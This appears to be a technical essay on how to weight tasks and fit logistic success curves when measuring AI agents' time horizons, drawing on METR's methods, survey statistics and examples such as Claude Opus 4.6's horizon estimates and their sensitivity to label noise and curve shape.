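weight of a task = target share of its bucket ÷ number of tasks in its bucket

To get the score, the evaluator averages each task's runs to get its success rate, multiplies that rate by the task's weight, and adds up the results. The weights within a bucket add up to its target share, so a bucket with four tasks can count as much as one with 60.

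### The equal-bucket average

The simplest target mix gives every bucket the same share. With five buckets, each share is 20%, and the score is the equal-bucket average, the plain mean of the five bucket rates. For model A on the two example suites, the weights are:

| Human time | A's success rate | Weight per task, easy-heavy suite | Weight per task, hard-heavy suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 94% | 0.33% | 5% |
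| 4 minutes | 80% | 1% | 3.3% |
| 16 minutes | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 64 minutes | 20% | 3.3% | 1% |
| 256 minutes | 6% | 5% | 0.33% |

On either suite, the five buckets contribute an average of 18.8, 16, 10, 4 and 1.2 points to model A's score. A therefore scores 50% on both suites, where its plain averages were 79% and 21%. Model B, the stronger model, scores 69% on both. An evaluator who tests A on the easy-heavy suite and B on the hard-heavy one now correctly ranks B above A.

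If the buckets have equal widths in log time, giving each an equal share of the total weight makes every doubling of human time count the same. This mix is called log-uniform. Even without weights, METR's suite is close to log-uniform at both ends of its time range. The SWAA tasks, which take 1 to 30 seconds, make up 29% of version 1.1 and cover 29% of its logarithmic time scale. Tasks of eight hours or more make up 14% of the suite and cover 11% of the scale.

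An equal-bucket average still depends on the range of task lengths the evaluator chooses, so it means little unless that range is reported with it. Adding a sixth bucket at 1,024 minutes, where A passes 1.5% of tasks, would lower A's score from 50% to 42%.

### Weighting to a real workload

A target mix can also come from outside the suite. Epidemiologists do this when they compare death rates between a country with many old people and one with many young people. They apply each country's death rate at every age to the same standard population, a method called direct standardization. Pollsters do something similar, called post-stratification, when they weight the age groups in a finished survey to match the census. In a task suite, buckets of tasks take the place of age groups.

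Suppose a team's records show that 30% of its tasks take one minute, 30% take four minutes, 20% take 16, 15% take 64 and 5% take 256. If the team weights the tasks to match this mix, A scores 66%. If it weights them by hours of work instead, the 256-minute tasks make up 47% of the total weight, and A's score drops to 20%. A would complete 66% of the team's tasks, but those tasks account for only 20% of the team's working time.

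An unweighted average also has a target mix, which is whatever mix the suite happens to contain. A's 79% on the easy-heavy suite is right for someone whose own work has that mix, with 60% of tasks taking one minute, but wrong for most other people. An evaluator who doesn't know what mix readers care about can publish each bucket's success rate and task count, so that readers can apply their own shares.

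### What the weights cost in precision

In the equal-bucket average on the easy-heavy suite, a task in the four-task bucket has 15 times the weight of a task in the 60-task bucket, so the score depends heavily on a few results. With one run per task and independent outcomes, the standard error of A's score (roughly the typical size of its chance error) is 3.2 percentage points for the plain average and 5.5 points for the equal-bucket average.

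The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for this loss:

effective number of tasks = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The weights sum to 1 and their squares sum to 0.0233, so the 100 tasks carry about as much information as 43 equally weighted ones. This loss of information is worth accepting if the evaluator wants to describe an even mix, because the plain average differs from A's score on that mix by 29 points.

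Kish's formula assumes that every task's outcome is equally variable. That is roughly true enough for this example, since a suite of 46 tasks spread evenly over the five buckets would give A the same standard error of 5.5 points. But an evaluator can't use the formula to decide which tasks to add. The four longest tasks have the largest weights, but A nearly always fails them, so their results vary little. Ten more 64-minute tasks would cut the standard error to 4.8 points, ten more 256-minute tasks would cut it only to 5.1, and ten more one-minute tasks would make almost no difference.

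Large weights also magnify labelling errors. If someone mislabels one of the 60 one-minute tasks as taking 256 minutes, it makes up a fifth of a bucket where A rarely succeeds, and A's equal-bucket average rises by 3.5 points on average. The plain average doesn't change, because it doesn't use the labels.

### Families of similar tasks

Bucket weights treat all the tasks in a bucket as equally informative, but tasks from the same family tend to succeed or fail together. Nguyen and Fithian compare three ways to weight families. Equal-task weighting gives every task a weight of 1. Equal-family weighting divides that weight by the number of tasks in the family, and METR's method divides it by the square root of that number. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts 16 times as much as a single-task family under equal-task weighting, the same under equal-family weighting and 4 times as much under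 METR's method.

The choice of weights can greatly change the success rate within a bucket. Suppose a bucket has ten tasks. Eight are versions of the same crossword puzzle in different sizes, and the other two are unrelated to the crosswords or to each other. A model that solves all the crosswords and fails the other two tasks scores 80% with equal-task weights, 33% with equal-family weights and 59% with METR's weights.

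Nguyen and Fithian treat the choice of weights as a choice of what to average over. Equal-task weights describe a task drawn at random from the suite, and equal-family weights describe a family drawn at random. Square-root weights are a compromise between the two and don't correspond to a natural population of tasks or families.

The square-root rule has a partial statistical justification. The correction for correlated runs also works for families. A family of 16 tasks carries as much information as 4 independent tasks if the correlation between its tasks' outcomes is 0.2. For a family of four, however, the square-root weight of 2 implies a correlation of 0.33, so no single correlation justifies the rule for families of every size. Nguyen and Fithian call the rule a heuristic. One of their models omits it and estimates from the data how much harder or easier each family is than expected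 from its human times.

Family weights reduce repetition, but they don't even out difficulty. In METR's suite they make the mix less even at the short end, because the 66 SWAA tasks belong to only five families. SWAA's share of the total weight is 29% with equal-task weights and 6% with equal-family weights. With METR's square-root weights it is between 13% and 17%, depending on the exact family sizes. An evaluator who wants both less repetition and a chosen difficulty mix has to combine the two kinds of weight:

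weight of a task = target share of its bucket × family weight of the task ÷ sum of the family weights in its bucket

Applied to the bucket with the crosswords, this formula keeps the bucket's share at 20% while reducing the crosswords' influence inside it.

In its March 2026 analysis of modelling assumptions, METR found that dropping the family weights changes its headline time horizons by less than 10%. The uncertainty from the choice of tasks is far larger, often a factor of two in either direction. A plain average over the same suite could be much more sensitive to the weights, because METR's horizons come from fitted curves that already account for task length.

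There is less published evidence on changing the difficulty mix itself. Kwa and colleagues' robustness checks include equal-family weights and "re-normalizing" the suite to mixes other than log-uniform. They describe the results of these checks together as "largely robust" but give no separate number for the change of mix, and they ran the checks on a slightly different version of the data. The closest published number is for a cruder change. In its 2026 analysis, METR found that removing the SWAA tasks altogether, which gives them zero weight, also changes horizons by less than 10%.

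### Rescaling length within families

One family's longest tasks may be shorter than another's shortest, and the two families may also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to length. A plot of success against length then mixes the effect of length with those other differences, and no weighting can separate them.

In an invented example, a model has to find lost objects and choose between products. The search tasks take 5, 10 and 15 actions, and the model passes 40%, 30% and 20% of them. The choice tasks take 20, 25 and 30 actions, and it passes 90%, 80% and 70%. Within each family, longer tasks have lower success rates. But a straight line fitted to all six points rises by about two percentage points per action, because the choice tasks are both longer and easier.

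One remedy is to rescale length within each family so that 0 is the family's shortest task and 1 is its longest. In the example, the average success rate then falls from 65% at 0 to 55% at 0.5 and 45% at 1.

*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of rescaling in a test of AI models as assistants on smart glasses. The assistant sees what the wearer sees and gives spoken guidance, which a simulated person, controlled by another AI model, carries out in a virtual building. The 120 tasks fall into six families of 20, including Guidance (step-by-step help with jobs such as cleaning up a laboratory) and Finding (remembering where objects went). The researchers measured each task's length by the number of actions it takes with an ideal assistant, then rescaled the lengths to a 0-to-1 range within each family.

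On this scale, success rates dropped quickly as tasks got longer, especially in Guidance and Planning, where the assistant must schedule work under limits such as a single oven. Success rates also differed widely between families. Claude Fable 5.1, the best model tested, passed 85% of Decision tasks, which often depend on a single judgement, but only 20% of Guidance tasks. Without rescaling, differences like these could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of length.

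After rescaling, a value of 0.5 can mean ten actions in one family and 50 in another, so nobody can read a time horizon off the scale. The scale also depends on each family's easiest and hardest tasks. Adding a 50-action search task to the invented example would move the 15-action task from 1 to 0.22.

A regression with family effects avoids both problems. It fits a separate starting level for each family and one common slope for length in the original units. In the invented example, it recovers the true drop of two percentage points per action in both families. It assumes that length has the same effect in every family, which would be doubtful for the smart-glasses tasks, where success fell faster in some families than in others.

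Because each of the six families has 20 tasks, weighting tasks equally and weighting families equally give the same overall pass rate, 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. Equal weighting is still a choice about which mix of tasks the overall rate should represent. A blind user might care only about the Accessibility family, where GLM 5.3 Flash passed 10 of the 20 tasks (50%) and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 6 (30%), though this difference could easily be due to chance.

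Wang and colleagues count every task equally in the benchmark's pass rates, but their scores for nine separate capabilities, such as memory and planning, give more weight to tasks with more checkpoints. Each task has one or more checkpoints for the capabilities it requires, and the researchers pool the checkpoints from all tasks. If a model passes all nine memory checkpoints in one task and fails the only one in another, its pooled score is 90%, while the average of the two tasks is 50%.

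### Empty buckets

Weighting cannot make up for an empty bucket, because the formula would divide by zero. Version 1.1 of METR's task suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. If a tenth of a company's projects take longer than that, results on this suite can describe only the other nine tenths.

An evaluator can still work out limits for the full mix. Suppose the suite covers nine tenths of a mix and A scores 50% on that part. A's success rate on the uncovered tenth could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall score lies between 45% and 55%. The range is narrower if we assume that success keeps falling with length. A passes only 6% of the longest tasks in the suite, so it should pass at most 6% of anything longer, and its overall score would be between 45% and 46%.

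For a strong model, the same assumption helps much less. A model that passes 90% of the longest tasks could pass anything from 0% to 90% of even longer ones, which leaves a nine-point range for its overall score. The missing long tasks therefore matter most for the best models. An evaluator could extend a fitted curve into the empty bucket, but the result would then depend on the shape of the curve instead of on any tasks of that length.

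### Tasks that are unlike real ones

Weights correct for the number of tasks in a bucket, but they can't make those tasks resemble real tasks of the same length. *How to game the METR plot* criticized the six tasks of two to four hours, most of which are cybersecurity contests. In a plain average over the 170 tasks of the 2025 suite, each of the six counts for 0.6% of the score. An equal-bucket average with about 17 buckets, one for each doubling of human time, would raise that to about 1%, giving a narrow set of tasks more influence.

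A broader objection is that the tasks in every bucket of METR's suite are cleaner than much real work. Their instructions are precise, and a program checks the answers. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, rarely penalize a single mistake and mostly take place in settings that change only when the model acts. METR's January 2026 note on the method's limits also distinguishes well-defined tasks from poorly defined ones, and messy tasks from clean ones.

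Kwa and colleagues rated their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as an unclear scoring rule or a mistake that can't be undone. The average task had 3.2 signs and none had more than 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Among HCAST tasks of the same length, each additional sign was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. At that rate, a task with 8 signs would have a success rate nearly 40 points below that of an equally long one with the average 3.2.

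The estimate is rough and may exaggerate the effect, because Kwa and colleagues chose the 16 signs partly in the expectation that they would trouble current models. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half of the suite. So clean tasks may make models look better than they are at real work of a given length without distorting how fast they improve. Since no task had more than 8 signs, we can't tell from the data whether this also holds for much messier work.

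Making a task messier may slow people down but raise a model's success rate. In one HCAST task, the model has to find a fact in a folder of documents. The researchers replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and made the instructions vaguer. People's time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, enough to move the task into the next of Nguyen and Fithian's buckets, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact name, didn't find it and guessed. The new instructions led it to search more widely. With only about a hundred runs across the two versions, the 16-point difference could be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that changes that slow people down must also lower models' success rates.

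The bucket a task falls into can depend heavily on whose completion time is used. One real issue from METR's own code required writing simple comments in ten Python files. Staff who maintained the code needed about five minutes, far below o1's 39-minute horizon, while an outside contractor took 93 minutes. o1 and two other models never fully succeeded in about 30 attempts. These failures are unsurprising if the contractor's time is used, but the maintainers' time puts the task in a bucket of short tasks that o1 usually passes, and no weighting of METR's short tasks would have predicted the result.

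In principle, an evaluator could sort tasks by messiness as well as length and weight each combination by its share of real work. But Kwa and colleagues found very few short tasks with high messiness scores, and the suite has no tasks with the scores they expect for a research paper. Many of the combinations that matter most would have no tasks, so the evaluator would need to add some before weighting could help.

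## Fitting a curve to unevenly spread tasks

A plain average needs weights to correct for an uneven task mix, but a fitted curve often doesn't, because it already accounts for each task's human time. Whether the curve needs weights depends mainly on whether it has the right shape.

### METR's model and its likelihood

For each AI model, Kwa and colleagues fit the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

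Here p is the probability that a run succeeds on a task with human time t. The fit has two unknowns, the 50% time horizon h and the slope β. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%. The same curve looks simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

On METR's tasks, β averages about 0.6 with base-2 logarithms, or about 0.87 with natural logarithms. Either way, each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

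To fit the curve, METR looks for the h and β that make the observed results most probable. It does so by maximizing the weighted log-likelihood, a sum over all tasks:

log L = Σ w × [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

S is the model's success rate on the task, p is the curve's prediction for it, and w is the family weight. The JSON task, with a success rate of 75%, adds −0.56 to the sum if the curve predicts 75%, −0.69 if it predicts 50%, and −1.16 if it predicts 99%. Confident but wrong predictions lower the sum the most. Since the formula uses success rates, a task with sixteen runs counts no more than one with eight.

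At the best fit, the weighted sums of S − p and (S − p) × log t are both zero. The first condition makes the curve's weighted average prediction equal the model's weighted average score, so a curve that is too low for some tasks must be too high for others. The second means that the errors have no linear trend with the log of task length.

### The bootstrap

METR gets its confidence intervals from a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a different suite of tasks. METR samples task families at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original suite. In the same way, it samples tasks within each chosen family and samples runs within each chosen task. It then recomputes the family weights and fits a new curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting horizons.

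These intervals are wide. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's January 2026 note, one of the measure's main authors said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all their horizons in the same direction.

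The bootstrap resamples the tasks and runs but keeps the human times and the logistic shape fixed, so the interval does not account for errors in either.

### Uneven counts with the right shape

Model A's success curve is exactly logistic, with h = 16 minutes and β = 1 in natural logarithms. The model scored 79% on the easy-heavy suite and 21% on the hard-heavy one, but a logistic fit to its average results gives a 16-minute horizon on both. At the true h and β, the difference between results and predictions averages zero at every length, so the two conditions for the best fit hold however many tasks there are at each length.

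The counts do affect precision. With one run per task on either uneven suite, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for A's horizon that runs from the estimate divided by 2.2 to the estimate multiplied by 2.2. On a suite with 20 tasks in each of the five buckets, the factor is 1.7. An even suite would need only 46 tasks to match the precision of the uneven suites, which have 100.

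Economists also have to decide when to weight survey data. Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2013), in *What Are We Weighting For?*, distinguish between describing a population and estimating how one thing affects another. A benchmark average is a description, so it needs weights whenever the suite's mix of tasks differs from the target mix.

Regressions are different because weighted and unweighted fits approach the same answer as the data grow, provided the model has the right form and the chance of including an observation depends only on the explanatory variables. In a success curve, the explanatory variable is human time, so an excess of short tasks does no harm by itself. Solon and colleagues warn that needless weights can reduce precision. Adding equal-bucket weights to A's fit on the easy-heavy suite hardly changes the horizon's standard error but raises the slope's by 35%.

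Weights meant to improve precision can reduce it. Studies of US divorce laws weighted each state by its population, on the assumption that larger states provide more information. In the reanalysis that Solon and colleagues describe, this roughly doubled the standard errors for the first eight years after a change in the law. People in the same state share many influences, so a state with ten times the population doesn't provide ten times the information. Weighting tasks by their number of runs would repeat this mistake.

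Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a stronger result for a broad class of models that includes logistic regression. If the curve's assumed shape is right and there are enough data, no method can beat the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor, even when the target mix differs from the mix in the data. If the shape is wrong, a fit using the previous section's weights, target share divided by actual share, is the best choice in certain worst cases. The guarantee for the weighted fit requires a limit on that ratio, and the ratio has no limit if the suite has no tasks in part of the target range.

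### Three buckets and a wrong shape

Suppose a model passes 90% of one-minute tasks, 60% of 16-minute tasks and 50% of 256-minute tasks, and that these rates are exact. No logistic curve fits all three, because a logistic curve would divide the odds of success by the same number over each four doublings of task length. Here the odds fall from 9 to 1.5 over the first four doublings and only from 1.5 to 1 over the next four.

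The table shows the best logistic fit for five task mixes. The slopes are for base-2 logarithms, so METR's average would be 0.6.

| Tasks at 1, 16 and 256 minutes | Fitted success rates | 50% horizon | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 0 | 90%, 60%, 20% | 30 minutes | 0.45 |
| 45, 45, 10 | 87%, 66%, 36% | 72 minutes | 0.31 |
| equal numbers | 86%, 69%, 46% | 154 minutes | 0.24 |
| 10, 45, 45 | 79%, 65%, 48% | 175 minutes | 0.18 |
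| 0, 50, 50 | 69%, 60%, 50% | 256 minutes | 0.10 |

The same model's horizon ranges from half an hour to more than four hours across the rows. Each curve fits best where most of the tasks are and poorly where there are few. A single task in a sparse bucket has little effect on the fit. The horizon is 34 minutes when one task in a hundred is long and the rest are split evenly between the shorter lengths, and 233 minutes when one task in a hundred is short.

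Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations I*, proved the general version of this for straight-line fits. The fitted slope depends on where the data lie unless the true relationship is straight, so two studies of the same relationship can get different slopes even if neither made a mistake. A wrong shape is also harder to notice over a narrow range, where almost any curve looks straight. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) covers regressions of all kinds, including logistic ones, and defines a fitted quantity as well-specified if it stays the same wherever along the scale the analyst collects data. The horizon in the three-bucket example is not well-specified by this definition.

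A bootstrap can't correct the problem. METR resamples tasks together with their human times, and Buja and colleagues show that this kind of bootstrap measures random variation correctly even when the fitted curve has the wrong shape. But the interval still surrounds a horizon that depends on the suite's mix of tasks. For the suite with 45, 45 and 10 tasks, more data in the same proportions would narrow the interval around 72 minutes, even though the model passes half of the 256-minute tasks.

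Weighting the buckets equally would raise the horizon on that suite from 72 to 154 minutes, the same as with equal numbers of tasks in each bucket. The horizon would then no longer depend on the suite's mix of tasks, but 154 minutes is still well short of 256, because weights only determine where the curve should fit best.

Solon and colleagues recommend reporting both weighted and unweighted results, because a large gap between them is a sign that the model may have the wrong form. METR ran a mild version of this test by removing the family weights, which roughly doubled the share of the very short SWAA tasks and barely changed the horizons. A stronger test would give every doubling of human time the same total weight.

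### Choosing tasks by their results

Even when the curve has the right shape, the fit can be biased if developers choose tasks according to whether models pass them. Solon and colleagues give the example of studying how people travel to work. Interviewing bus passengers at the station and drivers at the parking lot is cheap, but the researcher then sets each group's share of the sample in advance. Most estimates from such a sample are wrong unless the researcher weights it. Logistic regression is a partial exception, because this sampling biases its intercept but not its slopes.

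An error in a success curve's intercept causes an error in the horizon. If developers throw out half of the tasks that a model passes and keep all those that it fails, the odds of success halve at every length. The slope β stays the same, but if it is 0.87, the 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of 2.2. Weighting by task length can't correct this, because the selection happens among tasks of the same length.

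METR writes that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. It tries to make them equally fair to humans and models, and acknowledges that some selection bias is possible. Nobody has measured this bias.

### Why a better record gave a shorter horizon

Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon of any model METR had measured by March 2026, about 12 hours. The suite has few tasks much longer than that, so the curve's 50% point depended heavily on results on shorter tasks.

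To test this, METR changed all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though no result got worse.

This happens because the likelihood heavily penalizes unexpected failures on easy tasks. A steep curve with a long horizon predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9% and the model passes 90%, each such task adds −0.69 to the log-likelihood on average, about the same as if the curve had predicted 50%. A prediction of 90% would add only −0.33. The best fit is therefore a flatter curve, which predicts more failures on short tasks. But the curve has a single slope, so flattening it also raises its predictions for very long tasks, where few results constrain it, and the 50% point moves toward longer tasks.

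METR's figures allow a rough reconstruction of the two curves. In the test, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, from about 70 minutes to over two hours, so the slope against the natural log of task length rose from about 0.6 to 0.95. The curves cross between five and six hours. For a one-minute task, the original curve predicts 98% success and the steeper one 99.7%. For a 20-hour task, the original predicts about 42% and the steeper one about 32%.

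METR considers the original curve too shallow, which suggests that the 12-hour figure was too high. Failures on HCAST tasks of 1 to 15 minutes seem a more likely cause than the very short SWAA tasks, which are probably not the main reason because removing them all makes little difference. Of the models METR tested, only Opus 4.6 had a substantially shorter horizon after the change. The other models' horizons were further from the long end of the suite, in a range with more tasks to constrain the curve.

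### The regularization error

A mistake in METR's software had also been flattening the curves. Until 3 March 2026, the software did not maximize log L alone. It maximized

C × log L − β², with C = 10

The second term penalizes steep slopes, a standard technique called regularization. METR had no good reason to pull slopes towards zero and has since raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

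The penalty had lengthened the estimated horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. For example, Model B has a true horizon of 64 minutes and scores 69% on a suite with equal numbers of tasks at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes. Suppose the penalty halves the fitted slope. Because the penalty applies only to β, the average prediction must still match the average score of 69%, and a flatter curve can do this only with a longer horizon, 107 minutes. A weak model with a true horizon of 4 minutes would be estimated at 2.4 minutes. Model A's estimate would stay at 16 minutes because its horizon is in the middle of the suite.

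Kwa and colleagues tried different penalties in 2025 and found that the growth trend hardly changed. That check was reasonable for a six-year trend in which most models had horizons well within the suite's range. By 2026, the best models' horizons were close to the top of that range, and the choice of penalty noticeably affected their individual results.

### Dropping the public tasks

The 40% fall in Opus 4.6's horizon without the public tasks, which came mainly from RE-Bench, was unusual. For most other models, the 50% horizon changed by only 5 to 10%, in either direction. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, the previous version of the model, Opus 4.5, had left room for improvement:

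| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solve programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict results from small-scale experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's damaged embedding | 50% | 100% |

The four tasks make up less than 2% of the suite but are among its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, near the part of the curve that determines the horizon. They also appear to be the only members of their families, in which case METR's family weights don't reduce their influence. The aim in each is to get the best possible result on a measurable goal, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 does particularly well at such work. The model's horizon could have been much shorter if a different kind of eight-hour task had been used instead.

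### Errors in human time

The effect of an error in human time depends on the kind of error. If every human time were too long by the same factor, the horizon would be too long by that factor and the slope would not change. Using ordinary means instead of METR's geometric means would have roughly this effect, because it would raise the averages by about 25%.

Random errors in the length labels flatten the curve. Some easy tasks are labelled as long and some hard tasks as short, so success appears to depend less on length than it does. The longest labels are also more likely to be too long than too short, because overestimating a task's length can move it to the top of the range. Both effects tend to lengthen the estimated horizons of the strongest models.

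As a simple first check, METR reduced every label above eight hours to exactly eight. This shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15% and had less effect on older ones. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, which METR takes as a sign that they didn't result from a few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths. But no task in the capped data is labeled longer than eight hours, so those horizons are extrapolated and depend on the shape of the curve.

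The other check, called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), estimates the effect of removing label noise by adding more of it. METR multiplied the labels by random factors, with larger errors for expert estimates than for timed tasks, and refitted the curve. It did this for 200 simulated datasets at each of several noise levels. It then fitted a trend to the change in horizons as the noise increased and extended it back to the point where the labels would have no errors.

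For Opus 4.6, this gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% shorter than the original. On the private tasks alone it was 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the original. Both numbers are very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the labels already contain, the horizon rose by between 0 and 150%, depending on the simulated dataset. METR concludes that correcting errors in human time may shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference.

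Most of METR's tests suggest a shorter horizon for Opus 4.6, but their effects overlap, so they can't be added together. The alternative results generally stayed within the original confidence intervals.

### Fitting a curve to group scores

Many benchmarks publish only a score for each difficulty group, such as easy, medium and hard. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) fits the same logistic curve to such scores, which requires an assumption about how long the tasks in each group take.

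METR assumed typical times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes for the easy, medium and hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. These times came from an author's recollection of practising similar problems for job interviews. Within each group, METR spread the times evenly on a logarithmic scale from half to twice the typical time, so easy problems were assumed to take 4 to 16 minutes. For any h and β, averaging the curve over a group's range gives a predicted score for that group. METR then fitted h and β to the published scores by maximum likelihood. In the usual form of this calculation, groups with more tasks have more influence, so if the curve has the wrong shape, the fit again favours the largest groups.

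Errors in the assumed task times can make a fitted curve too steep. METR found a much steeper slope on LiveCodeBench than on its own tasks. For the slopes to match, hard LiveCodeBench problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones, rather than the assumed five times. METR thinks a 40-fold difference is unlikely and suspects that hard problems are harder in ways other than length.

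On multiple-choice benchmarks, even a model that knows nothing gets some answers right by guessing. METR therefore added a guessing rate c, which is one quarter for questions with four options. The usual form of the curve is then p = c + (1 − c) × σ(β(log h − log t)), which levels off at c instead of zero.

METR also left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models had a β below 0.25, with task length in base-2 logarithms. At that slope, doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by only 1.28, so a model that passes 50% of tasks at one length would still pass 44% at twice that length. A small error in the scores would then shift the horizon a long way.

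Video-MME, a test of video understanding that uses video length in place of human time, did not meet the rule. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this trend would put the model's 50% horizon at over 1,000 minutes, far beyond any video in the test. People can often skip to the relevant part of a video, so its length is a poor measure of how long a question takes them.

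METR also dropped individual models with a slope below 0.25 from benchmarks it kept. In the three-bucket example, this cutoff would exclude the model under three of the five task mixes. A low slope can therefore result from how the tasks are spread across lengths, as well as from a weak link between length and success.

If a benchmark publishes only an overall score, no fit can determine both h and β. METR then sets β to 0.6, the average from its own tasks, and finds the h that makes the average prediction equal the score. For model A, whose true slope is 0.69 on this scale, the method gives a horizon of 19 minutes on the easy-heavy suite and 13 on the hard-heavy one, instead of 16 on both. The curve is from the right family, but its slope is slightly wrong, so the task mix biases the result.

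On METR's own suite, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method and was never off by a factor of two. It was less accurate on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6. There, it used the high overall score of OpenAI's o4-mini to estimate a much longer horizon than the group scores supported, which exaggerated how fast models were improving.

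## Why the success curve is S-shaped, and which S fits

A success rate can't go above 100% or below 0%. If a model passes nearly all one-minute tasks and almost no 30-hour tasks, its success curve has to fall between those lengths and flatten out at both ends. Many formulas that do this, including the logistic curve and exponential decay, look like an S on METR's logarithmic time axis. On an ordinary time axis, exponential decay falls fastest at the start and has no S shape.

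A plot shows the whole S only if success falls far enough over the tasks' range of difficulty. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI answers to more than 6,000 mostly text-based tasks from US occupations. They fitted a logistic curve, as METR does, but success fell by only about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in human time. The curve drops from 74% at one minute to 55% at 1,000 minutes, and a straight line describes it almost as well. The log-odds of success fall by about 0.08 with each doubling of human time, compared with an average of 0.6 on METR's tasks.

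Mertens and colleagues pooled the results of 41 models, which could have flattened the curve, but adjusting for differences between models, workers and occupations made the slope slightly flatter, if anything. The workers also estimated the task lengths themselves, and errors in those estimates would flatten the curve. Even so, a steep S seems to be a feature of METR's suite and may not hold for other kinds of work.

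### What the logistic formula assumes

METR's results show that success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic formula adds the assumption that this fall is symmetric around the model's horizon, so if a model passes 80% of tasks a fifth as long as its horizon, it must pass 20% of tasks five times as long as its horizon. The formula also assumes thin tails, meaning that it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks and almost certain failure on very long ones.

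The table compares four formulas for a model with a 50% horizon of one hour. The logistic, Weibull and Cauchy curves also share an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. The exponential curve has only one adjustable number, so fixing its 50% horizon also fixes its 80% horizon, at 19 minutes. The Weibull curve comes from the study of how long things last before they fail, and the Cauchy curve is an S with very thick tails.

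| Human time | Logistic | Weibull | Cauchy | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 99.9% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 99.98% |
| 1 minute | 97% | 96% | 91% | 99% |
| 12 minutes | 80% | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| 30 hours | 5% | 0.05% | 10% | almost 0% |

For one-minute tasks, the success rates predicted by the logistic and Weibull curves differ by less than one percentage point, so distinguishing the curves there would take more than a thousand independent tasks. At 30 hours, about a hundred tasks would be enough, but METR's suite has very few tasks that long.

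### Equal human time, unequal difficulty

Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in latent difficulty, which makes the success curve shallower. Model C from the earlier examples passes 94% of 4-minute tasks, 50% of 16-minute tasks and 6% of 64-minute tasks. Suppose half the tasks of each length became as hard for C as tasks four times as long, and the other half became only as hard as tasks a quarter as long.

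C then passes 75% of the 4-minute tasks, the average of its old rates at 1 and 16 minutes. It still passes 50% at 16 minutes, and it passes 25% at 64 minutes. Its 50% horizon is unchanged, but its 80% horizon has dropped from 8 minutes to just over 3.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated how much this spread matters in METR's data. Moss put the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but at less than one minute for tasks drawn at random. METR had reported 15 minutes, and Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long.

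Researchers who work on METR's measure replied in the comments that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, so the fitted slope already reflects the spread in their difficulty. Moss agreed that it had been wrong to describe METR's figures as applying to typical tasks. One of the researchers, a statistician, also suspected that Moss had counted errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. His or her analysis handled tasks with estimated times separately and gave recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The spread in difficulty is real, but this exchange gives little reason to cut METR's 80% horizons tenfold.

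### Alternative curves for Claude Opus 4.6

In its March 2026 analysis, METR fitted eleven alternatives to its standard curve. The results varied most for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

Several alternatives keep the logistic shape. The shared-slope version gives every model the same β, so only the horizon differs. The reliability ceiling multiplies every prediction by 0.995, so the predicted chance of failure is never below 1 in 200. METR loosely based the 0.995 on human error rates for trivial tasks.

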